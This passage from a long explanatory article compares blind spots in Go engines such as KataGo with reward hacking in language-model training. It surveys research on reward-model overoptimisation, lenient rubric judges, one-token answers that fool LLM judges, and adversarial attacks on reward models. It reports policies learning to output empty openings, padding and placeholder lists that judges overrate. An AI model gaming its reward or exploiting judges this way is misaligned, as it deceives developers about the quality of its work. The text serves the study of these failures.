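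The defences also made the attacks harder for people to carry out, though not consistently. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits by copying the adversary trained against it. When he copied the larger-ring attack, he beat the same network on his third attempt, even at 4,096 visits.

This training only slightly reduced KataGo's ordinary strength. After nine rounds, the defended version was about 107 Elo weaker than the original at 4,096 visits, so it would score about 35% against the original. It was still far stronger than any human player. Developers could therefore do much more of this training without losing too much strength, if they had a more efficient way to find attacks.

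### Looking for mistakes during self-play

Directing ordinary self-play toward mistakes might find them with less computation. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) proposes a change to tree search that does this. Normally, a search gives more of its visits to the opponent's good replies as it explores them. Search-contempt stops updating these proportions after a small number of visits, then picks the opponent's replies at random in the same proportions.

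Suppose that after five visits to a position, the search has tried a natural but losing reply four times and the correct reply once. From then on it picks the losing reply 80% of the time, even if a longer search would show that this reply loses. The player therefore steers toward the position, much as the Go adversary steers toward traps. But here both players in self-play search this way, so their games keep reaching positions that a short search misjudges.

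In one of Joshi's chess games, the network scored a position at 0.004, or about equal, when White was losing, at about −0.82. Ordinary search avoided the position, but search-contempt entered it, which would have added the position and the game's result to the training data.

Joshi compared search-contempt with ordinary self-play, which varies its games by sometimes choosing weaker moves at random. With settings that gave both methods a similar share of decisive games, search-contempt won 37 games, drew 46 and lost 17. That is a lead of about 70 Elo, but with only 100 games the true lead could plausibly be from 20 to 120.

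Search-contempt also helped in games where the engine starts without its queen and has to rely on its opponent's mistakes. When the engine searched 20,000 positions per move, it won 82% of these games with search-contempt and 25% with ordinary search. Ordinary search did better at 800 positions per move, winning 35%, because a longer search gives more weight to the opponent's strong replies.

Joshi suggests that training on such games could make programs harder to attack, but has not trained a network this way or tested one against an adversary. The method may be less useful for rings than for chess tactics. It can steer towards a mistake only if the player's longer search detects the mistake, and KataGo misjudged some ring positions even with a billion visits. The method might help a program find the last few moves of a capture, but probably not the dozens of moves needed to surround the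 ring.

### Training against many opponents

The Go researchers suggest several other methods but tested none of them. One is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which keeps a population of players and trains each new one against a mixture of the others. A population could include players with very different styles, so it might discover rings even if nobody knew to look for them. The nine-round experiment was a narrow version of this idea, because each adversary started from the previous one and kept much of its strategy.

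Other methods aim for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, including one trained to exploit it. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which repeatedly adjusts a strategy towards choices that would have done better, helped a program beat poker professionals. DeepNash used a different method to find an approximate equilibrium in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a far larger game tree than Go.

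These programs show that such methods can work in large games. But an approximate equilibrium found by a neural network may have its own blind spots, and KataGo's record shows that good results against people don't rule them out. To check for them, someone would have to train an adversary against a Go program built this way.

The researchers also suggest reducing the computation needed for attacks by disturbing a network's internal activity instead of finding complete games that cause an error. Another idea is to let the defended program keep learning while the attacker trains. This might help in practice, but it would change the test because the attacker would no longer have a fixed target.

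### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed considerably since the May 2024 network. Version 1.16.0, released in April 2025, added a setting for positions where a pass would end the game, which makes the program properly search both passing and playing on. According to KataGo (2025), it is on by default for normal play. It should help against tricks like the original passing attack, which even a short search could defeat.

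The larger change has been KataGo's move to transformer networks. Version 1.16.5 added experimental tools for training them in May 2026, according to the release notes. In July, version 1.17.0 became the first official release that could play with them. According to KataGo's update log, they are "stronger and more efficient than all the prior models", although the Go researchers' own transformer had been weaker than a convolutional network with the same computing power. The project began moving its self-play to transformers in late August, and by mid-September its strongest confidently rated network was a transformer.

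The release notes and the update log report no tests of these networks against trained adversaries. The new networks are much stronger than the transformer the researchers attacked, and ResTNet's results suggest that transformer layers can help a network judge rings. But the researchers found a serious weakness in every KataGo network they trained a new adversary against, so the new networks probably have one too.

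## What happens when a policy is optimised against a learned reward model?

Researchers had to train a separate player against KataGo to find the positions that its evaluator misjudged. Training a language model against a fixed reward model can exploit similar errors without a separate player, because it reinforces whatever raises the score, including answers that the reward model overrates. In experiments since 2022, answer quality has usually improved at first and then levelled off or declined while the score kept rising.

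### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of the comparisons that reward models learn from, taken from PRISM, a dataset of people's choices between answers from different language models. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, because political positions change. The user preferred the longer answer. The label records only that choice, so this pair alone can't show whether the user chose it for its accuracy, length or caution.

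The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the Elo formula in different units. A lead of one reward unit means that people prefer the answer 73% of the time, which is also the expected score of a player with a 174-point Elo lead.

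Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log of the probability the formula gives the person's choice. If the network scores two answers at 1.2 and 0.4, the formula gives the first a 69% chance of being preferred. If the person did prefer it, the loss is 0.37 and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the person preferred the other answer, the loss is 1.17 and training moves the scores toward each other, by a larger amount. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and train the whole network on many such pairs.

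Only differences between rewards matter. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. A Go evaluator's +1 stands for a won game, but a reward of 3 means only that the model predicts that people will usually prefer the answer to one with a reward of 2.

### Two ways to use the score

In best-of-n selection, the developer leaves the language model unchanged, draws n answers to a prompt, and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

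Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, so that high-scoring answers become more probable. To keep it from drifting too far, developers usually subtract a penalty and maximise

(average reward) − λ × KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the policy before this training and π is the new one. The search in the human-like chess and Go programs balances a high score against the same measure of distance. The best possible solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A small λ therefore means strong optimisation.

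For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. Rank all the answers the policy might give from 0 (worst score) to 1 (best). Selection makes an answer at rank u about n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the natural logarithm of that ratio over the selected answers gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The unit is the nat. Best-of-16 comes to 1.8 nats, and for large n, drawing ten times as many answers adds about 2.3.

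### A large model in place of people

Measuring how optimisation affects quality takes so many judgements that collecting them from people would be too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer the gold model scored higher as the preferred one. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

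Gold reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and measure gold reward from the starting policy's average. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α is the rate at which optimisation helps and β the rate at which it does harm. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

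Here is the best-of-n formula with made-up constants, α = 1 and β = 0.2:

| Answers drawn (n) | KL in nats | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5 and falls to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers. Nobody draws that many, so in this example going past the peak mostly wastes computation. Drawing 60,000 answers still gives 93% of the maximum gain. The constants could be much worse for a poor proxy, though. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which increasing n in best-of-n must eventually lower the true reward.

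Reinforcement learning can go much further past its peak, because without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. It also needs more divergence to produce the same improvement or damage. With made-up constants of α = 1 and β = 0.4, its formula peaks at d = 4.5, or 20 nats, and the gain lasts until about 150 nats. So knowing that a divergence is safe for one method is little help in judging the other. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold peak.

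Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because its answers were already better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not produce better answers at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

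The gold model is a learned network of the same type as the proxies, so it may share errors with them that people would notice. The experiment also leaves out any gap between what people choose and what they want. It measures how far a small model departs from a large one, and real losses could be greater.

Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random noise doesn't explain the fall in gold score. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the optimizer's curse makes the selected answer's proxy score too high, but a higher proxy score still means a higher gold score on average. Gao and colleagues therefore link noise mainly to a smaller α.

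### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(K, log M).

The √K growth in the gain can be derived from a simple model where the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of n draws is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average, and picking it gives a KL divergence K of about log n nats from the original policy, so the gain grows with √K. The data set a separate limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others. Even a perfect ranking of those answers could only identify the best of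 2M.

The divergence worth using therefore grows only with log M. With ten times as many comparisons, it is worth using about 2.3 (log 10) more nats, which for best-of-n means sampling ten times as many answers. The benefit is small. Going from 100,000 to a million comparisons raises √log M by about 10%, from 3.39 to 3.72.

Even 2.3 nats may be optimistic, because it comes from the upper limit, which no known procedure fully reaches. The procedure that Aouad and colleagues construct compares every pair within a small set of answers, so M comparisons rank only about √(2M) answers. Ten times as much data then supports about 1.15 more nats. The two versions of the gain differ by a factor of at most about √2 when M is large.

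To test the rule, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

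The results clearly rule out growth as fast as √M. They are weaker evidence for √(log M), because a curve in plain log M explained 99.0% of the variance. When the researchers added realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) did. The researchers reweighted a fixed pool of answers, as an ideal version of reinforcement learning would, but did not train a language model that way or test human labels.

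In the theory, divergence beyond log M neither helps nor hurts, but Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall. The results differ because the theory's proxy gives every answer its expected reward given the data, so an answer the data give no information about gets an average score. A real reward model extrapolates and may give such an answer the highest score.

### Rubrics and direct methods

Some developers now replace the learned preference score with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on separate benchmarks, where GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times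 as much, graded the same answers.

On the medical questions, the two judges' scores for a model with 8 billion parameters rose together until about step 240. There the stronger judge's score, which serves as gold, peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%, and the gap between them grew from 29 points to as much as 44. The same thing happened at every model size:

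| Model size and subject | Peak gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Training reward, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medical | 31.2% | 28.2% | 98.0% |
| 4 billion, medical | 27.9% | 23.2% | 96.9% |
| 1.7 billion, medical | 19.8% | 16.3% | 97.2% |
| 8 billion, science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 94.8% |
| 4 billion, science | 63.2% | 41.6% | 96.2% |
| 1.7 billion, science | 50.3% | 34.4% | 92.7% |

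A peak is the best of about 30 noisy measurements, so it would be somewhat above the later average even if quality had stayed constant. That could explain part of the medical decline, but hardly the drops of 16 to 22 points in science. A fixed bias in either judge can't explain the declines either, since it would shift a whole curve up or down without bending it. The stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers changed, but this is unlikely to fully explain the declines, because the answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

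The weaker judge's mistakes were nearly all too lenient. At step 600 it rejected at most 3.1% of criteria that the stronger judge accepted, while the share it wrongly accepted was around 40%. General criteria such as "well-organized" appear on many prompts, so one template can earn the same undeserved credit on all of them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys many similar cases, including padding, flattery and invented reasoning.

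The problem remains without a separate reward model, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO starts from the best solution to the penalised objective above, which multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ). Solving for the reward gives λ × log(π/π₀) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so DPO can put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model directly on human choices.

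In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths and had GPT-4 compare the results with reference summaries. Win rates again rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With a weak penalty, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

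Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the fit isn't evidence for one cause over another. The smallest model was the quickest to decline and relied most on length. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between how accurately a model's implied rewards predicted human choices and how good its summaries were. A reward function can predict choices accurately on the pairs people compared and still favour poor answers that nobody compared.

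### Search guided by a learned verifier

The closest parallel to a game engine is a language model that searches through partial solutions, using a learned network, often called a verifier, to decide which to continue. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this kind of search on maths problems with 7-billion-parameter language models. One of their verifiers estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. Like AlphaGo's evaluator, it predicts the result under a particular policy, which here is the language model that writes the steps.

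Their search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions. At each step it generates eight continuations of each one, scores them all and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. The researchers compared it with sampling the same number of complete solutions independently. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of the final solutions was correct.

The search did much better with one solution per problem and worse with 32. The table shows its lead in percentage points on MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. In the last row, neither the language model nor the verifier had trained on level 5 problems.

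| Problems | Lead with 1 solution | Lead with 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | 21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 5 | 7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, untrained | 1.2 | −32.8 |

Yu and colleagues traced 77–89% of the failed searches to the verifier. In these searches, at least one candidate at some step could still have led to the right answer, but the search discarded every such candidate. This happened most often when such candidates were rare. Generating more candidates while keeping the same number did not help and sometimes made the results worse, as one would expect if a wider search finds more bad steps that the verifier overrates.

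Part of the trouble is that this search can't return to a line it has dropped, while the exploration bonus in Monte Carlo tree search eventually returns visits to a neglected move. The comparison also favours independent sampling, because a user who has 32 solutions still needs some way to recognise the correct one. A proof checker can do that in formal mathematics, but elsewhere the user often has only another imperfect verifier.

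*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies that last step with computer programs. A language model writes programs until one passes a set of tests. The tests are ordinary code rather than a learned network, but they can still accept a wrong program. The paper uses the limited tests of a standard benchmark to select programs and a much larger set to check which are correct.

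More attempts can't solve this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a correct answer. With unlimited attempts, that chance equals the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the attempts at a problem are correct, the limit is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5), or 95%. If 10% are correct, it is 69%, and if 1% are correct, it is 17%. Easy problems yield a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a passing program is least likely to be correct.

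More attempts therefore raise the success rate towards a ceiling, but they do harm once wrong answers carry a penalty. In the last case, if the penalty equalled the benefit of a correct answer, a user would do better to make no attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. Weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed. For many of them, no number of attempts could match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model.

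Using several verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. On a set of 500 maths problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. If three judges each have an independent 30% chance of accepting a wrong answer, the majority accepts it 22% of the time. If the chance is 70%, the majority accepts it 78% of the time. Voting strengthens the mistakes that most judges share, as with the chess networks that play their teachers' most common move.

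### Judges that accept empty answers

Some blind spots can be found without searching for them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one when a training run collapsed. A language model was learning to solve problems, and another model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with the correct solution and replied yes or no. The learner's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). It had stopped solving the problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge accepted as correct.

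The researchers then tried ten such empty answers, including a blank space, a full stop and a colon, on other judges. The table shows how often judges accepted them on one set of questions covering many subjects.

| Judge | Average of ten empty answers | Most successful one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
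| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest resisted most of the tricks on these questions. But a larger model from the same family was not necessarily harder to trick. The large Qwen model accepted empty answers more than five times as often as the small one, even though it was given the correct solution. Neither majority voting nor having the judge reason before deciding reliably helped.

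Like KataGo when it passed and lost, these judges made a mistake that a beginner would avoid, on input that was probably rare in their training. Unlike KataGo's, this weakness emerged during ordinary training, when Zhao and colleagues were not looking for one.

### Errors a policy can learn to trigger

An error rate alone doesn't show whether a reward is safe to optimise. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a verifier's error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can learn to exploit only systematic errors, by producing the property that triggers them.

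Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, at random. A correct answer earns an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2, so training still favours correct answers and the errors only slow it down. Now suppose the verifier also accepts every answer that begins with a certain phrase. A policy that solves 60% of the problems earns 0.62 on average by trying to solve them, and 1 by writing the phrase. If the phrase is rare at first, it hardly affects the verifier's measured error rate, but once the policy has produced it a few times, training will reinforce it.

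In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added controlled errors to the rewards for arithmetic problems. Systematically rejecting some correct answers had much the same effect as random noise. Systematically accepting some wrong ones produced anything from a lower plateau in performance to complete collapse. The outcome depended on which wrong answers the verifier accepted, not on its overall error rate, so a developer could not easily predict it.

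One blind spot of this kind is enough to produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. For example, a policy might give good answers 20% of the time, poor answers 70% of the time, and answers with a serious flaw that the reward model misses the other 10% of the time. The reward model scores good answers at 0.55, flawed ones at 0.60 and poor ones at 0.10. The table shows what happens as the penalty weight λ decreases, using the solution given earlier, which multiplies each probability by e^(r/λ).

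| Penalty λ | Good | Flawed | Poor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 46% | 28% | 26% | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 44% | 2% | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 42% | 58% | 0% | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0.60 |

At first, good and flawed answers both replace poor ones, and quality improves. When few poor answers are left, flawed answers start to replace good ones. The reward rises throughout. Before the policy is trained, this reward model would look accurate, because it scores good answers above seven out of eight bad ones.

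*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the early part of this process in a simulated robot that had to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward model, Robometer, scored camera images of each attempt. Training on its scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but also raised the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Rewarding actual success instead raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from chance. On a real robot, training with Robometer raised the wrong-drawer rate from 8.3% to 24.2%.

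A developer could easily have missed this, since the success rate was improving and the reward model had passed the usual test, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most failed attempts achieved little and were easy to recognise. A success scored higher than an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues conclude that an outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace, whether or not it scores higher than success. They tested this rule on a second task, in which the robot had to stack one of two cubes. Before training, they scored the robot's attempts in three arrangements of the cubes and predicted that training would make the robot stack the wrong cube more often in only one of them. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not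 rise in the other two.

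## Do reward models have what keeps game evaluators reliable?

In the drawer experiment, Robometer kept giving high scores to attempts on the wrong drawer because no outside signal corrected it. A Go evaluator that overrates a move is usually corrected, because the program plays the move, loses, and trains on the loss. Several features of games help keep evaluators reliable in this way, and reward models only partly have them.

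| Feature of games | In reward modelling | Closest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules and final results | Missing for most tasks | Proof checkers and program tests |
| Retraining on positions that stronger play reaches | Possible, but needs new labels | New comparisons of the latest answers |
| Search that checks a score before acting | Mostly missing | Several independent checks of one answer |
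| An opponent who punishes errors | Missing | A model trained to find overrated answers |

The result of a Go game doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the position, but a reward model's labels are opinions, because they record which answer somebody chose. If people tend to choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, more labels will only teach the reward model to copy that tendency more exactly. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues add that a single score has to cover truthfulness, tone, safety and much else, so a valid proof and an invented argument can receive the same score.

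For some tasks, such as writing a charming birthday poem, quality depends almost entirely on readers' opinions. The lack of a definite result, like a win or loss in a game, matters most when an answer can contain an error the judge can't see, such as a subtle bug in a long program.

In self-play, finishing the game is enough to label a new position, and the labels get better as the players improve. Developers can also collect comparisons of a language model's latest answers, but each comparison takes a judge's time, and the answers get harder to judge as the model improves.

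An engine tests a score by playing on from the position, and some of its lines reach the end of the game. A reward model can't test its score for a finished essay this way, because there are no further moves to play. Best-of-n only applies the same reward model to more answers, which makes it more likely to select one that the reward model overrates. Checking one answer several times, or running a program that a language model has written, is closer to what an engine's search does.

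Finally, a good opponent exploits a mistake, and the loss shows up in the result. When a language model gets a high score for a bad answer, nobody in the training loop gains by exposing the error. Even self-play only partly protects against such errors. Neither player in KataGo's self-play games attacked rings of stones, so the results kept supporting its evaluation that the rings were safe.

### Can a weak judge guide a stronger player?

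AlphaGo gives the best grounds for optimism, because its evaluator guided play far stronger than the games it had learned from. The evaluator only had to rank positions well enough for the search to improve play on balance. Judging is often easier than doing. For example, checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one. People might therefore train a reward model that improves a language model beyond their own ability, use the improved model to help them judge harder answers, and repeat.

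But the weak players AlphaGo learned from supplied games rather than opinions, and the rules determined who had won. A closer parallel to a reward model would be an evaluator trained on weak players' guesses about who stands better. Stockfish's first networks learned from something similar, the scores of an older engine. But those scores came from searches that looked ahead, and the engine programmer Connor McMonigle still needed game results to keep many rounds of such training stable.

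Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested weak teachers on chess puzzles and reward modelling side by side. They used language models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute varied by seven orders of magnitude. For each task, they trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels. To find the student's ceiling, they trained the same larger model on correct labels. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

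(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 62% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 10% of the gap.

| Task | Gap recovered | Effect of going through intermediate sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20%, often over 50% for the largest students | Small |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero to over 40% | Clear improvement |
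| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | None |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. In chess, they recovered most when the supervisor was only a little smaller. Burns and colleagues therefore tried a chain, in which each model labelled puzzles for the next size up, and the largest students improved. Self-play also works in small steps. The chain did not help in reward modelling, where even a slightly larger student recovered little.

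These chess models did not search and were not trained on game results, so a student could beat its supervisor only by using what it had learned before the experiment. The chess experiments are therefore a poor guide to how engines surpass their teachers, but a fair test of how well a model can learn from imperfect labels without search or game results.

The students also learned their supervisors' mistakes. In reward modelling with a large gap between the models, accuracy often rose and then fell during the student's first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about five percentage points more of the performance gap, but finding that point requires the correct labels. No method worked in every setting, but on language tasks, rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the recovered share from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest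 supervisor and largest student.

Burns and colleagues measured only how accurately the reward models predicted people's choices and didn't optimise a policy against them. They suspect that their set-up is easier than the real problem. The students had already been trained on a great deal of text by capable people, which included human-level answers. Human mistakes may also be easier for a future model to imitate than a small model's mistakes were for these students.

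Later studies more closely match how developers use reward models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains the strong model on its own outputs, and *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) evaluates weakly supervised reward models on preferences that differ from those in training.

### Is a policy optimiser an adversary?

KataGo is the best evidence for the opposite view. Its evaluator supported superhuman play for years while containing an error that a novice-level program could exploit. The adversary had to steer a whole game to reach that error, against an opponent that searched before every move, whereas a language model in training only has to write an answer that the reward model overrates.

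*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how an OpenAI team led by Paul Christiano accidentally over-trained a GPT model against a reward model that scored positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties happened to score very highly, so the language model learned to steer its text towards a wedding party whatever the prompt.

But the Go adversary was rewarded for beating KataGo, while a language model can also raise its score by writing better answers. Early in training, that is often easier than exploiting the reward model's errors. Developers can also limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. A policy optimiser is more like an engine's own search than like the adversary, because the search also favours whatever the evaluator scores highest. However, an engine can lose the game by playing an overrated move, whereas a language model isn't penalised for writing an overrated answer.

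Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, compared ordinary optimisation with a deliberate attack. Their adversary is a language model trained to write answers on which two reward models disagree. If R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ the score from another one, the adversary's reward is

R₁ − λR₂,

provided that R₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to the prompt. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the other model earns 21. A good answer that scores 2 on both earns −18, so the adversary gains nothing by writing well.

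Researchers attacked three leading reward models. They also trained an ordinary policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, to see how many reward model errors it would find by itself. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attack's answer above an ordinary one but human judges preferred the ordinary one.

| Reward model | Over-trained policy | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
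| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 79% |

The over-trained policy did about as well as a crude attack that swaps words for synonyms. In a separate test with a gold model, many of its answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. So optimising a policy is a much weaker attack than training a model to attack, at least over 240 steps. But in the longer rubric runs by Yang and colleagues, the answers deteriorated badly without any adversary.

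Deliberate attacks reveal many flaws in how reward models score answers. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model rewarded text without punctuation.

### Training on the attacks

Bukharin and colleagues then used such attacks to train sturdier reward models with 8 billion parameters. They added about 1,000 pairs to the usual data, each marking an ordinary answer as better than an adversarial one. The pairs needed no human labels, because the attack succeeded so often that the adversarial answer was almost certainly the bad one. They trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it again, and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

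Language models trained against the more robust reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps. In the test with a gold model, their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Accuracy on a standard test of reward models hardly changed, at 84.0% against 83.3%, so such a test reveals little about resistance to attack.

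KataGo's defences also stopped the attacks used to train them, but new adversaries then beat them. So if one attack method fails after two rounds, that is only weak evidence that a reward model has no serious errors left. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues attribute this to the attacks being too similar. KataGo had a similar problem with its ring positions, from which it learned particular shapes better than a general rule.

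The attack also can't find errors that the two reward models share, because the adversary gets no reward for writing an answer that both overrate.

### Several judges and cautious scores

Disagreement between reward models can also help during ordinary training. A developer can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores cautiously. Take three models and some made-up scores:

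| Answer | Scores | Average | Average minus standard deviation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.8 |
| Flawed, one model errs | 3.0, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.10 | −0.24 | 0.1 |
| Flawed, all models err | 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 | 2.90 | 2.82 | 2.8 |

Averaging the models' scores ranks a flawed answer first even if only one model errs. The two cautious rules reject that answer, but no rule helps if all the models make the same mistake. Luo and colleagues note that other researchers had already found that RoboReward, another robot reward model, accepted attempts on the wrong object, so combining it with Robometer might not have fixed the drawer problem.

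*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied this approach in Gao and colleagues' gold-model set-up. Reviewing that and similar work, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. Their measurements suggest one reason. Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary answers (−0.05), compared with −0.70 on adversarial answers. Disagreement therefore helps detect very strange answers, but penalising it throughout training mostly adds noise.

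Another approach, which takes less compute, is to average several scores from one network. *PIRA* (Xue, 2025) has a reward model score each answer under six differently worded instructions, and repeats the final scoring step twelve times with random parts of it switched off. In a test with a larger gold model, gold reward rose and then fell when the policy was trained on an ordinary reward model, but rose throughout when it was trained on the averaged scores. The policy also moved less far from its starting point with averaging, so averaging may have only delayed the peak. Because all the scores come from one network, averaging won't remove a mistake that the network makes however the instruction is worded. Using six instructions also multiplies the compute needed for scoring by six.

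### Retraining as the policy changes

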